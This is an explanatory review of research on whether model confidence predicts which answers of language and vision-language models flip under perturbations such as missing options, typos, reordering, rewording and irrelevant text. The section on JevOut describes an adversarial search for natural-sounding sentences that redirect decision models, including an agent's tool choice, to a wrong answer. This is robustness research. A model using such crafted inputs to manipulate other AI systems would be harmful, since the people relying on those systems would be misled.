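Uncertainty does respond to some other changes. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether perturbing an input raises a vision-language model's uncertainty by more than it varies between two separate sets of ten answers to the same unchanged input. It did in 112 of 168 settings that perturbed the image, but in only about half of the 120 that perturbed the text and in 10 to 14 of the 40 that involved both. So uncertainty may rise more readily when the image is damaged than when the question is, which would fit the result for the missing option.

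### Uncertainty beforehand still helps

To test the second hypothesis, about predicting flips, Fazla and colleagues took the answers that were correct on the original question and checked whether those that later flipped had been more uncertain from the start than those that didn't.

Answers that flipped had higher baseline uncertainty, on average, than answers that didn't. This held in all 96 combinations of 12 models and eight uncertainty scores when the researchers added an option, and in 85 when they replaced the correct one. The AUROCs give more detail by measuring how well each score separates flipped answers from the rest.

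| Model | Letter score, option added | Letter score, correct option replaced | Worst of the eight scores, correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.814 | 0.668 | 0.498 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.812 | 0.669 | 0.600 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.685 | 0.656 | 0.481 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.856 | 0.576 | 0.491 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.607 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.349 |
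| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.829 | 0.641 | 0.546 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.858 | 0.692 | 0.524 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.872 | 0.770 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.798 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.773 | 0.626 | 0.529 |

The letter score predicted failures better than chance for every model under both changes, which is the study's best evidence that uncertainty can predict which answers break. Its predictions were always weaker when the correct option was removed, though the difference was negligible for MedGemma-27B.

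The drop looks larger when measured by AUPRC. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter score's AUPRC was 0.616 against a chance level of 0.251 when an option was added, and 0.675 against 0.600 when the correct option was replaced. GPT-4.1-Mini's results were similar, at 0.548 against 0.293 and 0.630 against 0.555. When most correct answers fail, a list of the most uncertain ones contains only slightly more failures than a random list. For example, 97.3% of Molmo-7B's correct answers failed after the replacement, so its AUPRC of 0.984 was only slightly above the chance level of 0.973.

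How well uncertainty predicted failure in MedGemma-27B depended heavily on the score used. When the correct option was removed, the letter score had an AUROC of 0.670, but the score based on the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.349, meaning that answers it rated more uncertain tended to survive. Average token likelihood (0.409) and PRO (0.424) were also reversed. These three scores depend on the wording of the whole response, and an unusual medical term can make a response improbable without making the model less sure of its choice. This is a plausible explanation for the reversal, but Fazla and colleagues didn't test it. Someone who chose one of these scores because it had worked on another model could trust the most fragile answers.

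The scores that are good at finding errors aren't always the ones that are good at finding fragile answers. One of Molmo-72B's embedding scores was hardly better than chance at detecting errors (AUROC 0.55) but fairly good at predicting flips when the researchers added an option (0.765). Fazla and colleagues base this argument on GPT-4.1-Mini, whose embedding scores had almost the same average for flipped and stable answers. That example is weaker, because the same two scores reached an AUROC of 0.669 for predicting flips with an option added. The letter score was the strongest predictor of flips for most models, but agreement among samples was clearly better for Molmo-7B (0.795 against 0.685).

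Uncertain wrong answers also tended to change. When the researchers added an option, the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-VL-72B that became correct had about twice the agreement-based uncertainty of its wrong answers overall. An extra incorrect option shouldn't lead a model to the correct one, so some of these changes probably come from sampling the responses again. If so, resampling must also cause some of the flips from correct to wrong. There is little evidence about wrong answers when the correct option was missing. Fazla and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and report 25 to 139 such cases per model, but their own tables list only 5 for Molmo-7B and 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For MedGemma-4B, the pattern was reversed.

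### How far to trust the numbers

Baseline uncertainty is not yet a reliable predictor of individual flips, as Fazla and colleagues write in the body of their paper, although they write in their abstract that it "reliably anticipates which predictions will collapse". An AUROC of 0.648 means that if we draw at random one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped one will be the more certain about 35% of the time.

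Fazla and colleagues also use a weak baseline, which gives every answer the same prediction and so has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. A harder test would measure whether uncertainty adds anything to what a user already knows about the question, such as the type of image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 69.3% of MRI questions and 32.3% of histopathology questions. If histopathology answers are both more uncertain and more fragile, a score could get a decent AUROC just by separating histopathology questions from the rest. Fazla and colleagues pooled all eight image types when they measured flip prediction, so we can't tell how much of the signal would remain within one type. It may be weak for some types, because almost every score had an AUROC below 0.6 for detecting errors on histopathology and endoscopy questions, although the scores worked much better on MRI.

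Fazla and colleagues write that the flipped answers of Qwen2.5-VL-72B had agreement-based uncertainty "4.41 times higher" than the average correct answer. But the +4.41 in their table is a relative difference, so the flipped answers actually had 5.41 times the average uncertainty. Stable answers had a relative difference of −0.31, or 0.69 times the average, so flipped answers were nearly eight times as uncertain as stable ones.

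That ratio looks much stronger than the same score's AUROC of 0.771 because the average uncertainty is small. If ten samples nearly always agree, most correct answers have an uncertainty of zero, and a few uncertain answers among the flips can multiply the average without helping to rank the rest. For example, MedGemma-4B's flipped answers had about three times the average uncertainty by the agreement score, but the AUROC was only 0.582.

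The number of flips is a more serious problem. There are three ways to calculate the share of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's correct answers that flipped, and their results don't match when an option is added.

| Source of the figure | Option added | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level given for AUPRC | 25.1% | 60.0% |
| Counts of outcomes | 13.7% (82 of 598) | 61.2% (384 of 627) |
| Implied by the relative differences | 6.6% | 60.0% |

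The last row follows from the fact that both relative differences start from the average over all the correct answers, so the flipped and stable groups have to balance out. If a share $p$ flipped, then

$$4.41\,p = 0.31\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.066$.

The counts conflict with the reported accuracies as well. By these counts, 94 wrong answers became correct and 82 correct answers became wrong when the researchers added an option, so accuracy should have risen by about one point. The reported change is a fall of 6.8 points. The counts also imply that accuracy fell by about 31 points when the researchers replaced the correct option, twice the reported 15.6. For most of the other models, the counts add up to well over 1,680 (2,700 for Molmo-7B), so they can't be counts of distinct questions.

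Some of the gaps might come from different ways of combining up to 40 responses into one answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also gave no usable answer in 7.9% of its runs, more than any other model, sometimes because the picture was poor or didn't match the question. Neither explanation accounts for all the gaps. The AUROC is less affected than the AUPRC because it doesn't depend on how common flips are. But it does depend on which answers count as flips, and the three analyses evidently don't use the same list. The letter score beat chance 24 times out of 24, and this is the most reliable result because it repeats across models.

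### Is a question without its correct answer still the same question?

The researchers added an option without changing the correct answer. A model that had interpreted the image correctly should have given the same answer, so a changed answer is a sign of fragility.

Replacing the correct option is different because the model can't keep its original answer. To stay correct, it has to reject every remaining option and choose the new one. The answers that Fazla and colleagues count as stable in this test are therefore successful switches. The replacement is still a perturbation, but it also tests the model's ability to switch answers correctly.

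It also breaks the link between margins and flips, because the leading option is gone. The model now chooses between "none of the options is correct", which had no probability in the original question, and the most probable wrong answer.

They may still help indirectly, depending on how the model chooses. Take the hesitant and firm answers from the first section, with probabilities of 55% and 98%. Without the leading option, the runner-up has about two-thirds of the remaining probability in both cases. A model that picks the best remaining option would be equally likely to choose the runner-up in both, so baseline uncertainty would predict nothing. A model that judges each option separately should be more likely to reject all the other options in the firm case, because it gave them a combined probability of only 2%. AUROCs of around 0.67 suggest that the models do some of each, although the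 test wasn't designed to separate the two.

Models also seem to avoid "none" for reasons that have little to do with the question. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in text-only medical questions and tested 17 language models. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. Several open models chose it less often than random guessing would. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25% when the option read "I don't know" instead, and to 20% when it read "I need assistance".

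All three wordings let the model avoid a wrong diagnosis. If so many answers depend on which wording is used, part of the accuracy loss must come from a bias against choosing such options across all questions. The model's uncertainty about the original diagnosis doesn't measure that bias.

"None" also may not always be the right answer. If "mild" is removed from the eye question and the image is a borderline case, a clinician might reasonably choose "no disease". Fazla and colleagues didn't have clinicians check their questions. Bedi and colleagues did in a similar test on text questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. They kept only the 68 altered questions where a clinical expert confirmed that "none of the other answers" was the only correct choice. Accuracy still fell by 26.5 points for Claude 3.5 and by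 38.2 for Llama 3.3, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the collapse. They could still make flipped and stable answers harder to tell apart, which would lower the AUROC.

The added option also biases the test, perhaps in favour of the hypothesis. "None of the options is correct" is a natural choice for a model that doubts all the others, so this perturbation gives uncertain answers a reason to flip that a typo or a blurred image doesn't. The models' reluctance to choose "none" limits this effect, but an AUROC of 0.8 here may still overstate how well the same score would predict flips under an ordinary edit.

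The harder test may matter more to a hospital, because a list of candidate diagnoses can easily omit the right one and a warning beforehand would be valuable. But the test with the added option gives cleaner evidence that uncertainty predicts fragility.

### Older models

Fazla and colleagues published the study in June 2026 and revised it that November, but they tested older models. These came out in 2024 (LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen2-VL and Molmo) and 2025 (Qwen2.5-VL, MedGemma, GPT-4.1-Mini and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which the table lists as LLaVA-OV-8B). The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got only about half of the questions right.

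Newer models are much better at detecting a missing answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on the text questions that Griot and colleagues assembled.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Correct option missing, and the model noticed | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.582 | 0.819 |

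GPT-4.1-nano is in the same family as GPT-4.1-Mini, which Fazla and colleagues tested. Based on these figures, the collapse they found would probably be smaller in a current model, though GPT-5.5 still failed to detect about a third of the missing answers and was still highly confident when it was wrong.

The effect on flip prediction is harder to guess. Better confidence scores might also be better at predicting which answers will flip. But such a model would have fewer fragile answers to find, and the remaining ones could be those it gave with high confidence. The comparison of the two OpenAI models doesn't settle this, because it measured their confidence only on unchanged questions and didn't check whether correct answers flipped when the inputs changed.

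## Does it work when text is misspelled, reworded or reordered?

Misspellings change fewer answers than a missing option does, and confidence better predicts which answers misspellings change. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) misspelled words in French questions. For most answers that went from right to wrong, the model's top two options had been close before the misspelling. The pattern is similar when researchers reorder the options or reword the prompt, but much weaker when someone searches for a sentence that will change the answer.

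### Misspelled French

The benchmark has 4,200 multiple-choice questions of seven types, including review ratings, reading comprehension and mathematics. Each question comes with a lightly edited and a heavily edited version. To edit each question, Yu and colleagues either dropped apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropped accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The heavy edits changed about 10% of the words (5% for apostrophes) and the light edits about half as many. Each heavy version keeps the errors of the light one and adds more. Two language models screened every question, and three people checked a sample, to make sure the edits had not changed the correct answer.

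The margins here are measured in probabilities on the unperturbed question. Yu and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the model and took the most probable option as its answer, so resampling can't explain these flips, though it might explain some in the medical study.

On the 3,360 test questions, heavy edits lowered accuracy by only 0.63 to 1.79 points in the six models, but more answers changed than these drops suggest. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, 178 answers went from right to wrong and 133 went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 45. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which swapping easily confused words hardly moved accuracy but changed around fifty answers in each model.

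To see which answers flipped, Yu and colleagues divided each model's correct answers into quarters by original margin. These are the results for heavy edits, with flip rates calculated from the published counts and shares.

| Model | Correct answers that flipped | Share of those flips in the lowest-margin quarter | Flip rate in that quarter | Flip rate in the other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
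| Qwen3-8B | 115 | 86% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 83% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 94% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 178 | 63% | 22% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 116 | 85% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 87% | 12% | 0.6% |

In five of the six models, the quarter of correct answers with the smallest margins contained more than 80% of the flips, compared with the 25% or so expected if the margin were useless. Most answers in that quarter still did not flip, so a small margin is weak evidence that a particular answer will. A large margin is much stronger evidence that an answer will not flip, because fewer than 1% of the other correct answers in those five models did.

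The light edits produced fewer flips, and a larger share of those flips came from the lowest quarter in every model except Qwen3-32B. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 97% under light edits and 85% under heavy ones. The margin account predicts this pattern, although for most individual models the difference could be chance.

The edits also had little consistent effect across questions. Heavy edits reduced the correct option's lead over its strongest rival by only 0.10 to 0.22 in log-probability, on average, across all test questions. Among the answers that flipped, the average loss was 0.87 to 3.81. Flipped answers are expected to show larger losses than the rest, but the size of the gap suggests that some typos hit a word that mattered and most didn't, and the margin can't be used to predict which word someone will misspell.

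The margin worked even when calibration was poor. The two larger Gemma models had a calibration error of about 16 points on the original questions, compared with 4 to 6 for the Qwen models, but their lowest-margin quarters contained about as many flips. Uncertainty also responded better to these edits than it did when Fazla and colleagues removed the correct option. Average confidence fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points under heavy edits, about as much as accuracy did, though the two drops didn't match closely within each model.

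An important weakness is that Yu and colleagues pooled all seven kinds of question before dividing the answers into quarters. Qwen3-8B got about 56% of the review ratings right and about 91% of the reading questions, so its lowest quarter may contain many review ratings and few reading questions. Part of the signal could then come from the type of question, as with the image types in the medical study.

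These models are also fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but larger ones still lose accuracy when text is untidy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging of its word-level edits, which include typos and split words, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its result worse. But written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss across three kinds of edit from 2.79 to 2.38 points. These models still had plenty of flips to predict, but the results cover accuracy and don't show whether confidence would have predicted them.

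### Options in a different order

Reordering a list of options shouldn't change a model's answer. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested this on Laya, a small model that scores every option in a single pass instead of writing a response. They used 951 questions with three, five or twelve options, mostly about sorting messages such as customer complaints. They rotated the three- and five-option lists so that every option appeared once in every position, and put the twelve-option lists in six random orders. Laya changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of the questions.

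Khan and Logesh L then trained Laya further on similar questions, shuffling the options during training. The resulting model, Maya, changed its answer on 7.2% of the questions. This table groups the questions by the model's average confidence.

| Average confidence | Questions (Laya) | Unstable (Laya) | Questions (Maya) | Unstable (Maya) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 317 | 53.9% | 19 | 73.7% |
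| Middle | 317 | 15.8% | 171 | 28.7% |
| Highest | 317 | 7.6% | 761 | 0.7% |

Laya had 245 unstable questions, and 171 of them were in its least confident third. Flagging that third would catch about 70% of the unstable questions, but it would also flag 146 stable ones.

Khan and Logesh L kept Laya's confidence cut-offs for Maya, so Maya's groups aren't equal thirds. After training, 80% of the questions were above the upper cut-off. Flagging only the questions below the lower cut-off would catch 14 of Maya's 68 unstable questions, but flagging all those below the upper one, a fifth of all the questions, would catch 63. So confidence separates Maya's stable and unstable questions very well, but Laya's lower cut-off is too low to catch most of the unstable ones.

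These figures probably make confidence look more useful than it would be in practice, because they average confidence over all the orderings instead of measuring it on a single one. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in the original order and 0.5 in two other orders, where it picks a different answer. The average is 0.63, which looks like a warning, but a user who saw only the original order would see 0.9.

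Here too, a flip is any change of answer, including from one wrong option to another. Laya was right 41.6% of the time on the unstable questions and 78.6% on the stable ones, so some of the questions its low confidence detects are ones it couldn't answer in any order. Many of these weren't in English. On Tamil questions with three options, Laya was right 36% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and changed its answer to 89% of them. It changed its answer to 19.7% of the English questions. The confidence groups mix all the languages, so a simple language detector might have found many of the same unstable questions.

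The order of the options matters because Laya favours some positions over others. When Khan and Logesh L gave it twelve options with identical descriptions, it assigned an average probability of 18% to the most favoured position and 4% to the least favoured. Reordering moves this advantage from one option to another, which is most likely to change the answer when the options already had similar probabilities.

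They also trained a version in which every option starts at the same position and the options can't influence one another. Reordering the options changed only 0.5% of its answers because it caused almost no displacement, even though this version was still wrong about 14% of the time, much like Maya, and was presumably unsure of many answers.

Laya is also unusually sensitive to order. On three of the question sets, reordering changed 1.9% to 31.7% of Laya's answers, compared with 0% to 2.4% for Gemma 4 31B, a much larger language model.

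### Different wordings of the same request

The idea that confident answers depend less on wording appeared earlier in *ProSA*, where Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked language models the same questions with twelve different prompts. Some prompts put the question plainly, and others gave the model a role, made an emotional appeal or specified the form of the answer.

They measured sensitivity as the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt led to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model fails under one prompt, 11 of the pairs disagree, for a score of 0.17. If it fails under three, 27 disagree, for a score of 0.41.

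Zhuo and colleagues compared these sensitivity scores with confidence in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Each model was most confident on the questions where its sensitivity was lowest. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to prompts essentially reflects confidence.

That goes further than their evidence. Like Khan and Logesh L, they averaged confidence over all the versions of a question, so they didn't test whether confidence under one prompt predicts what happens under another. On their sensitivity score, a question also counts as perfectly stable if the model gets it wrong all twelve times. A question the model always gets wrong with high confidence therefore strengthens the correlation, even though its answer could never flip from correct to incorrect.

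### Sentences chosen to change the answer

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested changes that, unlike ordinary typos, were chosen to make a model fail. They used four decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of options and can, for example, pick the next tool for a software agent. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added natural-sounding background sentences, trying up to 64 times per question to make the model switch to its most probable wrong option.

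The additions weren't supposed to change the correct answer. Three annotators examined 250 additions that had worked and judged, by majority vote, that 91.6% were natural and left the correct answer unchanged.

Xu and colleagues redirected between 61.4% and 73.2% of each model's correct answers. A single sentence not aimed at the wrong option redirected only 2.2% to 8.4%. The next table shows how often the search succeeded, by the original probability of the correct answer.

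| Model | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.6% | 77.9% | 45.5% |
| OpenSourceJev | 86.4% | 78.8% | 67.3% |
| Von | 89.0% | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| Plain Qwen | 92.9% | 84.6% | 59.3% |

Confidence still helps rank answers, since the success rate falls from left to right in every row, but it no longer identifies a group of safe answers. Reviewing every Jev answer with confidence below 0.7 would mean checking 21% of the correct answers and would catch only 29% of those that Xu and colleagues could redirect. In the French test, checking the least confident quarter would have caught 63% to 94% of the flips.

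The model's confidence after the change may not reveal the failure either. For 36% of the correct answers to which Jev originally gave a probability of at least 0.9, the search found an addition that raised the wrong option's probability to at least 0.7.

The kind of question mattered at least as much as confidence. Among the answers to which Jev gave a probability of 0.9 or above, Xu and colleagues redirected 6 of the 46 about legal arguments and 41 of the 51 about choosing a software tool. A user who judged by probability alone would trust the tool choices far too much.

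This experiment measures whether a well-chosen sentence can change an answer, not whether an ordinary one will. The low rate for untargeted sentences suggests that most of these answers would survive ordinary additions. Xu and colleagues don't break that rate down by confidence, so we can't tell whether confidence would predict those rarer flips better.

### How comparable are the results?

In all four studies, less confident answers were less stable. None reports an AUROC for this, but three publish grouped results that allow a rough estimate. The estimate treats all answers in the same group as tied, so the ungrouped scores would probably give a somewhat higher AUROC.

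| Change | Confidence comes from | What counts as a flip | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy French misspellings (Yu and colleagues) | the original question | correct becomes wrong | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Option order, Laya (Khan and Logesh L) | the average over all orders | any change of answer in three to six orders | 0.77 |
| Option order, Maya (Khan and Logesh L) | the average over all orders | the same | 0.90 |
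| Prompt wording (Zhuo and colleagues) | the average over twelve prompts | correct under one prompt and wrong under another | not available |
| Chosen sentences (Xu and colleagues) | the original question | correct becomes one particular wrong answer in at least one of up to 64 attempts | 0.59 to 0.70 |

Maya has the highest number, but it isn't the best evidence because Maya's average confidence includes the reordered questions whose answers it is supposed to predict. Only the French study and the study of chosen sentences start from correct answers and measure confidence before the inputs change. Of the two, the French result is the better guide to everyday mistakes.

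The number of attempts also affects what counts as a stable answer. Laya changed its answer to 26.7% of the twelve-option questions when tested with six random orders, and to 35.2% of the same questions with 24. Xu and colleagues redirected 40.4% of Jev's correct answers within 16 attempts and 61.4% within 64. Yu and colleagues made only one heavily edited version of each French question, so some of the answers that survived would probably have flipped if the typo had been in another word.

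## How much of the signal survives careful measurement?

A modest part of the signal survives. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an uncertain answer can change even if the question stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) compared a model's uncertainty with how much irrelevant text changed its performance. The correlation was as high as 0.66, but it dropped to 0.21 once they removed the part due to chance.

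### Nonsense before the question

Zhang and colleagues made up 10,000 nonsense words and combined them into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They added these passages before 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, using each passage twice. The models wrote no reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed.

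The share of correct answers in 20 tries estimates a model's chance of getting the question right. Call the difference between the share with a passage and the share without one $\Delta_i$ for question $i$. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, whether it is a gain or a loss:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

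Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in the chance of a correct answer among the 10% of questions where it drops most. Suppose a test has ten questions. The chance of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3 on one, rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on another, and stays the same on the other eight. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

These are the results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

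| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
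| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, although its chance of being right moved by an average of 4.3 points per question. Gains on some questions must have added a little over two points to overall accuracy, and losses on others must have removed the same amount. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most made up 88.3% of the total movement.

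The last two columns are already corrected for chance. Even if the passages had no effect, two sets of 20 answers to the same question could contain different numbers of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this chance difference by drawing simulated "before" and "after" groups from the answers given without a passage. GPT-5.5's worst tenth appeared to lose 20.6 points, but the worst tenth in the simulation lost 10.6, so about half of the apparent loss came from chance.

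Models that reason in writing before answering should be more stable than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

### Different models fail on different questions

On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model's changes between two halves of its own trials. On MMLU-Pro, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The researchers estimated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

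A zero correlation could also mean that the same questions are unstable in every model but improve in some and get worse in others. If the same fifth of the questions were unstable everywhere, and chance decided whether each one improved or got worse, any two models' lists of most degraded questions would share about half their entries. On MMLU-Pro, two such lists of 50 questions shared only about eight, compared with five expected by chance.

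The questions that broke one model are therefore a poor guide to which will break another. Ambiguous wording doesn't predict failures either. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models flag ambiguous or incomplete questions, and the flags were unrelated to how much the answers changed. Both findings strengthen the case for a score that comes from the model itself.

Which questions are fragile for a model also depends on the passage. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10-token passages had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100-token passages, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000-token passages. A baseline score can't account for such differences because it is the same whichever passage is used.

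### Uncertain questions change more, in both directions

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's chance of answering correctly without a passage. The score is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, and zero for one it always gets right or always gets wrong. Calculating it requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it on new questions. It can also miss uncertainty, since a model that gives 20 different wrong answers to a question scores zero.

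This score was compared with the changes on all 1,690 questions, apparently for GPT-5.4 alone. Uncertain answers changed more than others, but the score had almost no correlation with the direction of the change (−0.08 before correction). A user could expect uncertain answers to be less stable, but could not expect them to become less accurate overall.

This is partly because the score is 0.16 both for a question the model gets right 20% of the time and for one it gets right 80% of the time, although accuracy has more room to rise on the first and to fall on the second. Direction is less of a problem for flip prediction, which starts from correct answers that can only stay correct or become wrong. The result therefore doesn't contradict the medical and French studies, which both looked at initially correct answers.

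### Where the 0.66 came from

Suppose a passage has no effect, so that the model's chance of being right is $s$ both before and after. The share of correct answers in 20 independent tries has a variance of $s(1-s)/20$. The variance of a difference between two independent shares is the sum of their variances. Since the true difference is zero, this is also the expected squared difference:

$$E[\hat\Delta^2] = \frac{s(1-s)}{20} + \frac{s(1-s)}{20} = \frac{s(1-s)}{10}$$

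Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured change. At $s = 0.5$ the expected squared change is 0.025, and at $s = 0.95$ it is 0.00475. The uncertain question appears to change more than five times as much, though neither has changed. The expected squared change is exactly a tenth of the uncertainty score, so measured change and uncertainty would be correlated even if the passages had no effect.

A second problem is that the same 20 answers without a passage determine both the uncertainty score and the starting point for measuring the change. If a model that nearly always gets a question right happens to get it wrong three times in those 20 tries, it looks more uncertain than it is. When it then does as well as usual on the 20 tries with the passage, the recovery looks like an effect of the passage.

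Zhang and colleagues solved both problems by splitting the trials.

1. Divide the 20 answers without a passage into three groups of six or seven, and the 20 answers with a passage into two groups of ten.
2. Calculate the uncertainty score from the first of the three groups only.
3. Use the other groups to measure the change twice, each time from a different group without a passage and a different group with one. Call the results $d_1$ and $d_2$.
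4. Use the product $d_1 d_2$ in place of the squared change.

Each measurement is the true change, $\Delta$, plus its own random error. The errors are independent, so the expected product of two measurements is $\Delta^2$. If the passage has no effect, the product averages zero whether $s$ is 0.5 or 0.95. This method gave a correlation of 0.21, averaged over 200 random splits.

The split removes the false correlation but not the random error in each measurement, and six or seven answers give only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with measurements this noisy, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Dividing 0.21 by 0.43 suggests a true correlation of about 0.5, but this is rough because the formula behind the 0.43 applies to a different kind of correlation from the one they reported. Even so, the true correlation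 is probably higher than 0.21, though lower than 0.66.

The chance of a correct answer can also change more on questions where the model is uncertain. Lowering the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, by one unit takes a chance $s$ of 0.5 down to 0.27 but a chance of 0.95 only to 0.87. To check whether this explained the result, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with changes in log-odds and again found a correlation of 0.21. They also simulated the same small shift on every question, which produced almost no correlation.

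These checks don't rule out the explanation. If a model's chance of being right falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, its log-odds drop by about one unit, but 20 tries will almost never reveal the change. The simulated shift was only 0.19, which was the average after gains and losses cancelled, and many individual questions moved much further. Still, the explanation doesn't count against using uncertainty to predict failures. A confident answer is supposed to be safer because its larger margin makes the same push less likely to overturn it.

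A more serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues combined four benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-5.4 got 81.2% of MMLU-Pro questions right and 11.5% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the benchmarks.

### Flips when nothing has changed

Sampling alone can make a model's confidence predict which answers flip from correct to wrong, even when the perturbation has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question once before such a perturbation and once after, with probability $s$ of answering correctly each time. If the first answer is correct, the second is wrong with probability $1-s$. Correct answers therefore flip 45% of the time when $s$ is 0.55 and 2% of the time when $s$ is 0.98. If a set of initially correct answers contains equal numbers of both, the model's confidence predicts the flips with an AUROC of 0.80.

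Taking a majority vote over several responses reduces the number of these flips. The next table is for the case where all the wrong responses give the same option and ties are broken at random.

| Chance that one response is correct | Flips on asking again, one response each time | Flips on asking again, majority of ten each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 38% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 2% | practically none |

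Voting helps a lot when the model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, and much less when it does so 55% of the time. It doesn't correct the AUROC, which is 0.81 for the same mix of 55% and 98% answers, because the few remaining flips are all among the 55% answers. So we can't tell from a high AUROC whether the perturbation or the sampling caused the flips.

In the medical study, Fazla and colleagues took majority votes over responses sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (lower temperatures make sampling less random). Their baselines don't show how many answers would have flipped if they had asked the original questions twice. Sampling may have caused many of the flips when they added an option, but it can't explain the collapse when they removed the correct option.

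Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, doesn't make its answers fully repeatable. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model used as a judge agreed with itself on 96.7% of outcomes in one repeat at temperature zero and 93.3% in another. Rewording the judge's instructions changed more verdicts. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 or higher for the repeats and 0.68 after the rewording. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that an evaluation's conclusions can also change when researchers only draw a new sample.

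*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability between runs of the same prompt from stability between versions of a prompt. The distinction comes from psychological testing, where a person might take the same test twice or take two versions of it.

### Comparing an edit with a repeat run

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make this comparison. The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models three yes/no questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They edited the patient descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of doubt or adding colorful language. Each model answered each question ten times for the original description and ten times for each edited version.

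If an edit has no effect, the ten answers given before it and the ten given after it are interchangeable. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the 20 answers at random between "before" and "after" 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The real difference was significantly larger in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

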